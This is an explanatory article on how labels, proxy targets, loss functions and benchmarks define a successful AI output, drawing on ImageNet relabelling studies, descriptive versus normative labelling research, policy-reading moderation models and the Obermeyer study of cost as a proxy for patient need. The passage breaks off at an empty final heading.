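# What counts as a successful AI output, and how training objectives define it

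## How training and testing define a successful output

In supervised learning, developers build an AI system from examples with recorded answers. Such systems can name the objects in a photograph, look for disease in an X-ray or estimate a patient's risk. The developers adjust the system until its outputs come close to the recorded answers, then test it on further examples with the same kind of answers. The system's success criterion is the full rule they use to score an output. It includes the recorded answers, the formula that compares an output with them, and the cases and moments to which they apply that formula. An output can satisfy the criterion without giving users what they wanted to know.

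ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, was the central test of image recognition for nearly a decade. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet picture that shows a computer mouse, a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a hoodie, a T-shirt and a window shade. ImageNet permits only one label for it, "computer mouse", so a system that answers "desk" gets no credit even though the picture shows a desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) traces such labels to how the collection was made. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class, then asked annotators whether that class was present, but didn't ask what else the pictures showed.

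Beyer and colleagues had human raters judge several candidate labels for each doubtful case among the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use for testing. They counted a system's first answer as correct if it matched any label the raters had accepted. Under this rule, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, rose from 76.1% to 82.9% with no change to the network. ImageNet's original labels scored 90.0%, slightly less than the best systems of 2020. Volkov and colleagues have since re-annotated all 50,000 pictures. They find that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the pictures need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With their labels, accuracy rises by 5 to 6 percentage points for language models that accept images, and by at most 1.2 points for the networks they class as supervised. Some of the gain comes from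 accepting more than one label per picture, which makes the test more lenient, and Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing the new figures directly with the old.

A result in the 2020 study suggests why the supervised networks gain so little. Pictures in the class "desktop computer" nearly always also show a monitor, a keyboard or a desk, so a system that picked at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two leading systems matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which object ImageNet's makers were likely to have been searching for, which raises the score but is of little use to anyone who wants to know what is in the picture.

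### From example to test

Suppose a hospital wants software to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each training example pairs an X-ray with a target, or label, which is the recorded answer the system has to reproduce, such as the word "pneumonia" in a radiologist's report. The system is a long formula with adjustable numbers. These numbers are arbitrary at the start, and so are the outputs. A loss function turns the gap between an output and its target into a single number, the loss, and the training program changes the adjustable numbers slightly in whichever direction makes the loss smaller. It repeats this over all the examples, usually many times.

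The procedure is old. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels, sorted them into two classes, and corrected its coefficients whenever it put an image in the wrong one. Hardt and Recht class it as an early instance of the method that still does most of the work in machine learning. (Chat assistants also learn from a reward signal, often a score for human approval, in place of a fixed target.)

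Developers hold back some examples from training to use in the test. A good score on these is evidence that the system found a pattern and did not just memorise answers. But the held-back examples normally come from the same source as the rest, with targets from the same kind of record. Radiologists' reports, for example, supply the pneumonia system's targets in both training and testing. The source that testers treat as the right answer is the reference standard, which developers often call "ground truth". *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on an 11-month study of a large health care organisation trying out five AI tools. All five came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly in the trials. The article advises buyers to look past the figures and find out what the ground truth was.

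### Four choices inside a success criterion

Developers decide which question to ask, which record to treat as the correct answer, how to score errors, and which cases to score them on. A bad decision on any one of these can make a system go wrong, even when the other three are sound.

Choosing which question a system should answer is harder than it looks. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. In the group that worked on organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. Hospital records contain answers only to the second question, so a system that learns from them will reproduce past allocation, whether or not it was fair.

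Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use "problem formulation" to mean turning a vague goal into a variable that a system can predict. They followed one case from inside a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who needed a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and its staff agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. To predict that, they needed the dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. They did have rough credit scores for about a tenth of their leads, and market research indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of a loan, so they tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Many scores came as ranges that included the cutoff, such as 476 to 525. The models did at best slightly better than chance, and the company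 halted the project.

A proxy is a target that stands in for something nobody recorded. CarCorp had built a chain of proxies, in which financeability stood in for quality, the dealer's decision for financeability, and credit score for the dealer's decision. Even a model that predicted credit scores perfectly would have ignored the differences between dealers that the staff had started with. Each substitution was reasonable given the available data, and most mismatches between target and purpose probably arise this way.

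The choice of test cases affects scores even when the target and scoring method stay fixed. When another team repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to make a fresh test set, ImageNetV2, systems scored 11 to 14% lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes the drop to pictures with several valid labels, on which a strict one-label rule penalises correct answers, rather than to systems over-adapting to the old pictures. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier explanation, a statistical bias in how the replication selected its pictures. A test made of difficult cases runs a related risk, since systems can fail on a picture because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, an audit from November 2026, checked pictures in one such test set, ImageNet-Hard, against annotations by Volkov and colleagues. Of the 5,464 pictures it could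 match to these annotations and reach a decision on, 32% had no correct label.

### The loss function fixes the ideal output

The rule for scoring errors determines which answer is best. Suppose that three past patients, alike in everything on record, needed 0, 0 and 10 extra days in hospital, and a system has to give one number for the next such patient.

Under squared error, the loss for an answer x is the square of its distance from the outcome. The three patients' outcomes are 0, 0 and 10 days, so the total loss is x² + x² + (10 − x)². Its slope is 6x − 20, and the total is lowest where the slope is zero, at about x = 3.3, the mean. Under absolute error, the loss is the distance itself. Raising the answer from 0 to 1 day adds a day of error for two patients and removes a day for one, so the total gets worse, and the best answer is 0, the median. If the score counts wrong answers, 0 is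 best again because it is the most common outcome and is wrong for only one patient, while 3.3 is wrong for all three.

None of these answers is a malfunction. A planner providing beds for many such patients needs the mean, because multiplying 3.3 days by the number of patients gives about the right total. The better answer for a patient who asks what usually happens is 0 days.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulated, very volatile asset price to show that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks best. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts its true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has a slightly lower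 absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. When Gneiting divides each error by the forecast, the optimist scores best. A fourth forecaster, who knows the measure in advance and tailors the forecast to it, does at least as well as the other three on every measure. Gneiting concludes that it is meaningless to ask for "some" forecast and then score it by "some" measure. Whoever commissions a forecast has to announce the measure beforehand, or name the quantity they want and use a measure that fits it.

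When yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean of the outcomes is the share of yeses, so a system that minimises squared error tends toward a probability. For example, if 80% of patients of a certain kind are positive, its output for those patients tends toward 0.8. A system that minimises the number of errors instead tends toward the majority answer, which Hardt and Recht call the minimum error rule. To turn a probability into a decision, developers set a threshold above which the system answers yes. The threshold should be 50% if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, and higher or lower if one is worse.

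### The same patients under two targets

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with a cough and fever. Some show cue A on the X-ray, some show cue B, some show both, and most show neither. The intended quantity is whether a patient has pneumonia, and the hospital has two records that could stand in for it: the radiologists' judgments and the results of a laboratory test. The example isolates the effect of choosing one record over the other.

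| Cues on the X-ray | Patients | Radiologists call pneumonia | Laboratory test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| A only | 100 | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| B only | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| Neither | 600 | 30 (5%) | 30 (5%) |

A system that is given only the two cues must give the same answer for every patient in a group, so it makes the fewest errors by giving the answer that matches the target for most of them. If the target is the radiologists' call, the best rule flags everyone with cue A, which matches the call for 90 + 80 + 160 + 570 = 900 patients, or 90%. If the target is the laboratory test, the best rule flags everyone with cue B, which matches the test for 90 + 70 + 120 + 570 = 850 patients, or 85%.

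Each rule does worse than the other when judged by the other's standard. The B rule agrees with the radiologists on only 72% of patients, and the A rule agrees with the laboratory on only 77%. The two rules give opposite answers for the 300 patients who have exactly one of the cues. Of the 270 patients who test positive in the laboratory, the A rule misses 150 and the B rule misses 60.

A hospital choosing between the rules needs medical knowledge about how each record relates to the illness, which the table doesn't provide. The laboratory test might detect bacteria that a patient carries harmlessly, or the radiologists might habitually overlook a faint sign. The A rule's higher figure of 90% shows only that the radiologists' calls are easier to predict from these two cues, so it isn't a reason to prefer that rule.

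### AUROC and calibration

Developers of medical systems usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as their main result. They rarely report only the percentage of correct answers, because it depends on how common the disease is and on the score threshold for calling a case positive. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positive cases that the system catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the probability that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

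AUROC measures only how well a system ranks patients by risk. If a system halved all its probabilities, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, though the stated risks would now be badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual values. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated system gives a 20% risk, about 20 turn out positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that developers publish the AUROC, a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, and a measure of whether the system leads to better decisions. Hardt and Recht caution that AUROC is limited even as a measure of ranking. They draw two curves with the same area, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, one system catches 80% of the positive cases and the other catches 50%.

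AUROC and calibration both depend on the target used as the reference standard. Suppose a system has learned from the radiologists' calls in the example above and gives the four groups risks of 90%, 80%, 20% and 5%. Measured against those calls, its AUROC is 0.89 and its calibration is perfect. Measured against the laboratory test, the same scores have an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a system trained on the laboratory results. Training on the radiologists' calls instead of the laboratory results therefore lowers AUROC by only 0.03, even though it reverses the answer for 300 patients in 1,000.

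Calibration reveals more, but only when checked at each level of predicted risk. The system's average predicted risk is 24%, close to the 27% of patients who test positive. But it predicts a 20% risk for patients with only cue B, 60% of whom test positive, and an 80% risk for patients with only cue A, 30% of whom test positive.

### Why more data cannot repair a wrong target

More examples help with some faults. With only 1,000 patients, chance could distort the percentages in the smaller groups, and adding patients would reduce that distortion. Random recording errors also do little lasting harm. If a clerk reversed 10% of the radiologists' calls at random, the share of recorded pneumonia among patients with only cue A would drop from 80% to 74%. That is still a clear majority, so with enough patients training would arrive at the same rule as before.

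The gap between the radiologists and the laboratory runs in a consistent direction within each group, so it does not average out. A million more X-rays with radiologists' calls would make the 20% figure for patients with only cue B more precise, and the system would have more justification, by its own criterion, for leaving those patients unflagged. Sharper images or additional cues could raise its score above 90% by making it a better imitation of the radiologists.

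A test will not expose a flaw in the record used for training if the test data come from the same record. Passi and Barocas, discussing arrests as a stand-in for crime, point out that developers who mislabel the training and test data in the same way cannot tell when the model is wrong. Testing also misses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target but has no bearing on the intended quantity, if the shortcut appears in the test data too.

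Even flawless labels can define the wrong target. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues against the label-matching conception of accuracy, on which a model is accurate to the extent that it reproduces reliable labels from representative data. He uses the term "target specification bias" for the error that arises when the variable decision makers have in mind differs from the one the labels capture. For example, a doctor often wants to know how patients would fare, or what a diagnosis would be, if everyone received the same care or the same tests, but records hold only what happened under the care and tests that people actually got.

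A small amount of different data can reveal a disagreement that more of the same data would miss. If the hospital ran the laboratory test on just the 200 patients who had cue B alone, it would find 120 positives in a group where the system had flagged no one. That result would show the hospital that it has a choice to make, although it would not prove the laboratory right.

### Construct validity

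*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows vocabulary from social scientists, who have dealt with this difficulty for much longer than computer scientists. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers operationalise a construct by inferring it from things they can observe, under assumptions about how the two relate. Income can stand in for socioeconomic status, but it will underestimate the status of an artist with inherited wealth and low earnings. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

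Construct validity is the degree to which such a measurement captures what its makers intend. Jacobs and Wallach say that it is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence. They distinguish seven aspects. Face validity is how plausible the measurements look, and content validity is whether they cover the whole construct and nothing else. Convergent validity is agreement with validated measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that the measurements do not track a different construct more than they should. Predictive validity is whether the measurements predict relevant facts outside the measurement, and hypothesis validity is whether they support what researchers already believe about the construct. The last aspect is the consequences of using the measurements.

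Using this list, staff at the invented hospital could check convergent validity by comparing the radiologists' judgments with the laboratory results group by group. They could check predictive validity by tracking which patients later got worse or responded to antibiotics. Agreement between two measures can mislead if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that also rely on arrests, and that this agreement would be falsely reassuring.

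The same questions apply to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. Desai and colleagues caution that two benchmarks for one concept can disagree because one of them is bad or because their makers understand the concept differently. Their clearest case is the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its ranking of the models is closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so a model may do well on it by reasoning well. Developers often report no bias benchmark other than BBQ in recent commercial model releases.

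## Rule violations labelled as facts or as judgments

Software that checks posts against a code of conduct or looks for cheating in exams has to decide whether something breaks a rule. Since most such rules forbid something observable, there are two seemingly equivalent ways to collect training labels. People can be asked directly whether the rule has been broken, or they can be asked whether the forbidden feature is present, with code then inferring the violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras et al., 2023) found that the two methods produce different labels, and that the difference carries over into the systems trained on them.

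They invented four codes, each of which forbids three features.

| Setting | An object breaks the code if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
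| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; a threat; obscene language |

For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues gathered 2,000 photographs or comments and hired labellers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They split the labellers into two groups and had 20 people in each group label every object. One group answered three yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone answered yes to any of the three. The other group read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the answer. The researchers call the first group's factual labels "descriptive" and the second group's direct judgments "normative".

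If the features alone determine whether a rule was violated, the two methods should agree on average. People will differ over how big a "large" dog is, but that should affect both groups equally.

### Fewer violations when people judge the rule

The factual labels produced more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. The researchers also compared the two groups on each object separately, and found significantly different labels for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with clothing and dogs in between. With 20 people in each group, this test detects only large differences, so 12 votes for a violation against 9 would not be significant.

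The gap was usually wider on contentious objects, which Balagopalan and colleagues defined as those where at least 20% of the factual labels differed from the majority. The two methods produced significantly different labels for 63% of contentious meals. The researchers had picked objects in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so these percentages don't indicate how often the two methods would disagree in an ordinary school or forum.

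Part of the gap could arise because someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If labellers wrongly said yes to each question 10% of the time, independently, the inferred rule would flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of harmless objects. This can't explain the whole gap, because the factual group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the judging group did. The order of the questions doesn't explain it either, since in a check on part of the data, people who knew the rule gave much the same verdicts whether they assessed the features before or after giving them.

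The people who judged violations directly had read the rule and so knew the setting, but this was not the main reason their labels differed from the factual ones. The setting can matter, since an outfit may show a lot of skin for an office and very little for a night out. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third condition, in which labellers answered the factual questions but were told what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the factual labels. For comments, the share whose factual labels differed significantly from the direct judgments rose from about 4% to 10%, when it should have fallen if missing context explained the gap. The context was brief and did not mention a rule, so the two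 groups may still have pictured the task differently.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the object the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description does not. This is one interpretation, which they did not test.

### What the trained systems learned

For each code, the researchers trained one version of a network on the factual labels and another on the direct judgments. They used ResNet-50 for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They then tested both versions against direct judgments of objects held back from training. In all four settings, the version trained on factual labels was less accurate and reported more false violations.

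To show how large the drop in accuracy was, the researchers damaged the better training data until accuracy fell by the same amount. They had to put random errors in 20% to 40% of the labels or remove 50% to 95% of the data. The comparison applies only to the size of the drop, because extra data helps with random errors but not with a consistent difference between factual labels and direct judgments. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain dog large, ungroomed or aggressive, but only 45% would say that it breaks the pet code. A system that learns the majority answer will flag the dog if it is trained on factual labels, but not if it is trained on direct judgments.

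On the comments, the choice of labels appeared to matter more than the choice of model. Replacing ALBERT with a larger model, BERT, while keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by 2.12 percentage points, whereas keeping ALBERT and switching to direct judgments raised it by 5.54 points. This evidence is weaker than the results for photographs because accuracy varied considerably between training runs, some comparisons were not statistically significant, and which of the two models did better depended on the random starting values.

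### Which label is correct

The training results count direct judgments as correct, which favors the version trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such systems are supposed to reproduce the decisions people would make. On that view, the right label is arguably a person's answer to whether the object breaks the rule.

They leave open how people ought to apply norms. One method is to establish the facts first and derive the verdict from them by logic. Another is to reach a verdict and then give the facts that justify it, as many institutions do. Juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict. US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes up the reasons, and many government agencies give reasons only when someone challenges a decision.

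The facts-first method is attractive because it seems to leave less room for prejudice. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that factual records can also be biased, as when rearrest is used to measure reoffending. They add that the gap also appeared for meals and dogs, where prejudice against protected groups is an unlikely cause. They propose collecting direct judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, which costs more than reusing existing labels. They also want dataset makers to publish the exact question they asked labellers.

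This answer suits a developer who wants to imitate fair-minded judges. But a school that wants its sugar limit applied to the letter, for example, could reasonably prefer the factual labels and consider the judges too lenient. The school has to choose, because the experiment shows that the two sets of labels are not interchangeable.

Balagopalan and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings and participants they studied. All the labellers came from one online marketplace, and the researchers expect judgments to vary across groups, cultures and time. Their study therefore doesn't show that factual labels always lead to harsher systems, although the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* draws roughly that conclusion.

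### Whose view the labels record

The word "descriptive" has another meaning in research on labelling. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses it for labelling that invites annotators to give their own opinions, so that the dataset records what they believe. In what the paper calls prescriptive labelling, all the annotators apply a single view, which the dataset's makers have set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a system to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most dataset makers never choose between the two, and the resulting datasets serve neither purpose well.

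In an experiment on this contrast, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The experiment measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators who said whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached 0.20. Those who used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech reached 0.78. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition and reached 0.15. So the detailed guidelines produced the agreement, and the impersonal wording of the question did little by itself. High agreement means that the annotators applied the same standard, which could still be a bad one.

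Röttger distinguishes labels by whose view they record, while Balagopalan distinguishes them by whether people describe an object or judge it. Balagopalan and colleagues place both of Röttger's paradigms on the factual side, since "hateful" and "meets the criteria for hate speech" both describe a post. This classification is debatable for the prescriptive paradigm, because deciding whether a post meets written criteria is very close to deciding whether it breaks a rule. An experiment that kept the detailed guidelines and changed only the question would show whether people are still more lenient when they judge violations.

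*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that in ordinary prescriptive labelling, annotators don't record which guideline led them to each label. The judging group in the 2023 experiment kept a simple record of this kind by ticking their reasons. Such records let a developer see which part of a rule people read differently.

### Language models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train older moderation classifiers on thousands of examples labelled under a policy. The classifiers are not given the policy itself, so they have to infer what it prohibits from the examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as an input along with the content, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes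 a similar set-up, in which the model estimates the probability that a piece of content violates the policy in its prompt.

This makes the violation itself the target, but people still have to supply the right answers. OpenAI trained an internal predecessor of its models by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

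How much of a policy a model is given affects how strictly it moderates. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, models flagged far more of the randomly chosen posts than the researchers had. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and brought the better models closer to the researchers' rate. In the 2023 result, a bare list of features also produced more violations than the full rule, though the cause may be different. Bluesky's detailed rules contain explicit exceptions, so the models may have flagged fewer posts because they were applying those exceptions.

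With the full policy, the best model caught 67% of the violations among the random posts, while Bluesky's own system caught 12%. However, 45% of the posts the model flagged were harmless, whereas Bluesky's system raised no false alarms. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were violations, so these percentages are rough. The decisions treated as correct are also open to dispute. When two models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

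Other tests check whether a model can work through a policy rule by rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asks models to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and list every rule it violates. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the models tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of one another. This fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditional rules, and to 12.9% when it was written in terms of invented concepts. A common error was to apply an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its wording. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a moderation system's final label "only a proxy" for whether the system applied the policy correctly. The paper tests the intermediate steps, including whether a model identifies cases it can't decide without more information, such as the purpose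 of a graphic image.

Both benchmarks use the facts-first method, in which the correct answer is whatever follows from the rules once the facts are settled. They also exclude cases that reviewers found ambiguous, where people's verdicts are most likely to depart from the facts they report. A high score on either benchmark would therefore be little evidence of whether a model judges close calls as people do.

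Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared models with people more directly. In one of their scenarios, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot breaks the purpose but not the wording. Both wording and purpose influenced the verdicts of the 115 human participants and of the language models, and this held for the models even on scenarios written after their training data ended. A factual label recording only that a dog was present would miss the influence of purpose. The models' answers varied less than people's, so they reproduced the typical verdict better than the range of disagreement.

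Language models' factual and normative answers can also be inconsistent. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) reports that models' answers about whether a video showed a crime did not match their answers about whether to call the police. A developer who uses a language model to label training data therefore still has to decide which question to ask.

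## Patient need measured by cost or by illness

Developers of medical risk scores often take their target from existing records. In the United States, insurance claims are a convenient source because they record what each patient's care cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that used cost as a proxy for the need for care. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

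Health systems use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they apply scores of this type to about 200 million people in the US each year. Ideally, health systems would know which patients would benefit most from a place. Instead, they assume that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and the score's manufacturer assumed that those patients would cost the most.

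The researchers obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The software used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

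### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

The researchers' main test was a form of calibration. If R is the score and Y is some outcome, the score is unbiased when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome.

Black and White patients with similar scores later had similar healthcare costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

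The algorithm failed when measured against illness. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar control alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

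The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 a year lower among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly spending, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients at every level of illness. A White patient with four illnesses would cost $8,000, while Black patients who cost $8,000 would average 4.9 illnesses. A perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score, so better cost predictions would not close the gap in illness.

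Comparing average spending would have missed the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses. Less of the spending on them went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research for possible reasons. Poorer patients can struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance, and some Black patients have less trust in the health system or meet doctors who underestimate their pain. The hospital's data can't show how much each of these contributes.

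### Retraining on three targets

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They again left out race, trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. One model predicted total cost and another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

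| Target in training | Their share of total costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the patients picked by the total-cost model account for about a third more spending than those picked by the conditions model. But the Black share of the selected patients varies much more, nearly doubling from the total-cost model to the conditions model. A developer who compared those two models only on avoidable costs would see 18.7% against 18.2%, and could easily conclude that the choice of target hardly mattered.

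The researchers call this "label choice bias". To test for it, they compare the share of Black patients in high-risk groups of similar size, picked by models with different targets. The test shows that the choice of target affects Black patients, but not which target is right.

The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation without any retraining. Of the patients the original score placed above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers compared the White patient just above the line with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the line were equally sick, when 46.5% of the group above it was Black. The swaps used each patient's race and actual number of illnesses, whereas a real score has to predict illness and these models did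 not use race. The 46.5% therefore indicates how large the disparity was, not what a new target would achieve.

Doctors' judgment did little to make up for the use of cost as the target. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. Filling the same number of places with the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

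### The case for predicting cost

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable. The programme exists partly to save money, and it may be able to save the most on the patients who will cost the most. Claims data also measure cost well, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

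The researchers reply that total cost is a poor target even for saving money. Care management programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wants savings therefore has reason to predict avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, doing so also raised the Black share of the high-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%. A health system that mainly wants to manage chronic illness could predict the illnesses themselves.

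This is a strong argument against using total cost as the target, but it doesn't show which of the other two targets is better. Both rest on the assumption that the patients in greatest need gain the most from the programme, but some very sick patients may gain little.

### When a proxy is biased

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use diagrams of cause and effect to work out when a proxy will mislead in this way. Illness causes spending. If race were related to spending only through illness, equally ill patients would cost the same on average whatever their race. Spending would then be an imprecise proxy for illness but an unbiased one. The proxy is biased if race is also connected to spending by a route that bypasses illness, such as poorer access to care. Written as a condition, a proxy P for a true outcome Y is unbiased across groups A when

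P ⊥ A | Y,

which says that once the true outcome is known, the group carries no further information about the proxy. This version applies when the outcome causes the proxy. If the proxy comes first, as when high blood pressure stands in for a later stroke, Y and P change places.

A biased proxy also undermines attempts to make a model fairer. Mhasawade and colleagues showed this with synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the hospital's records. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at spending would think the model overestimated Black patients' needs, and might add race as an input to correct it. Adding race equalized spending at that score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model's predictions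 now reflected the lower spending on Black patients, so their scores fell further relative to their illness.

The developer could discover this only by checking against a second, better measure. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to detect a biased proxy without an unbiased one. Their assumption is questionable, because patients need access to a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the count understates how much sicker they are.

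### What developers and regulators did

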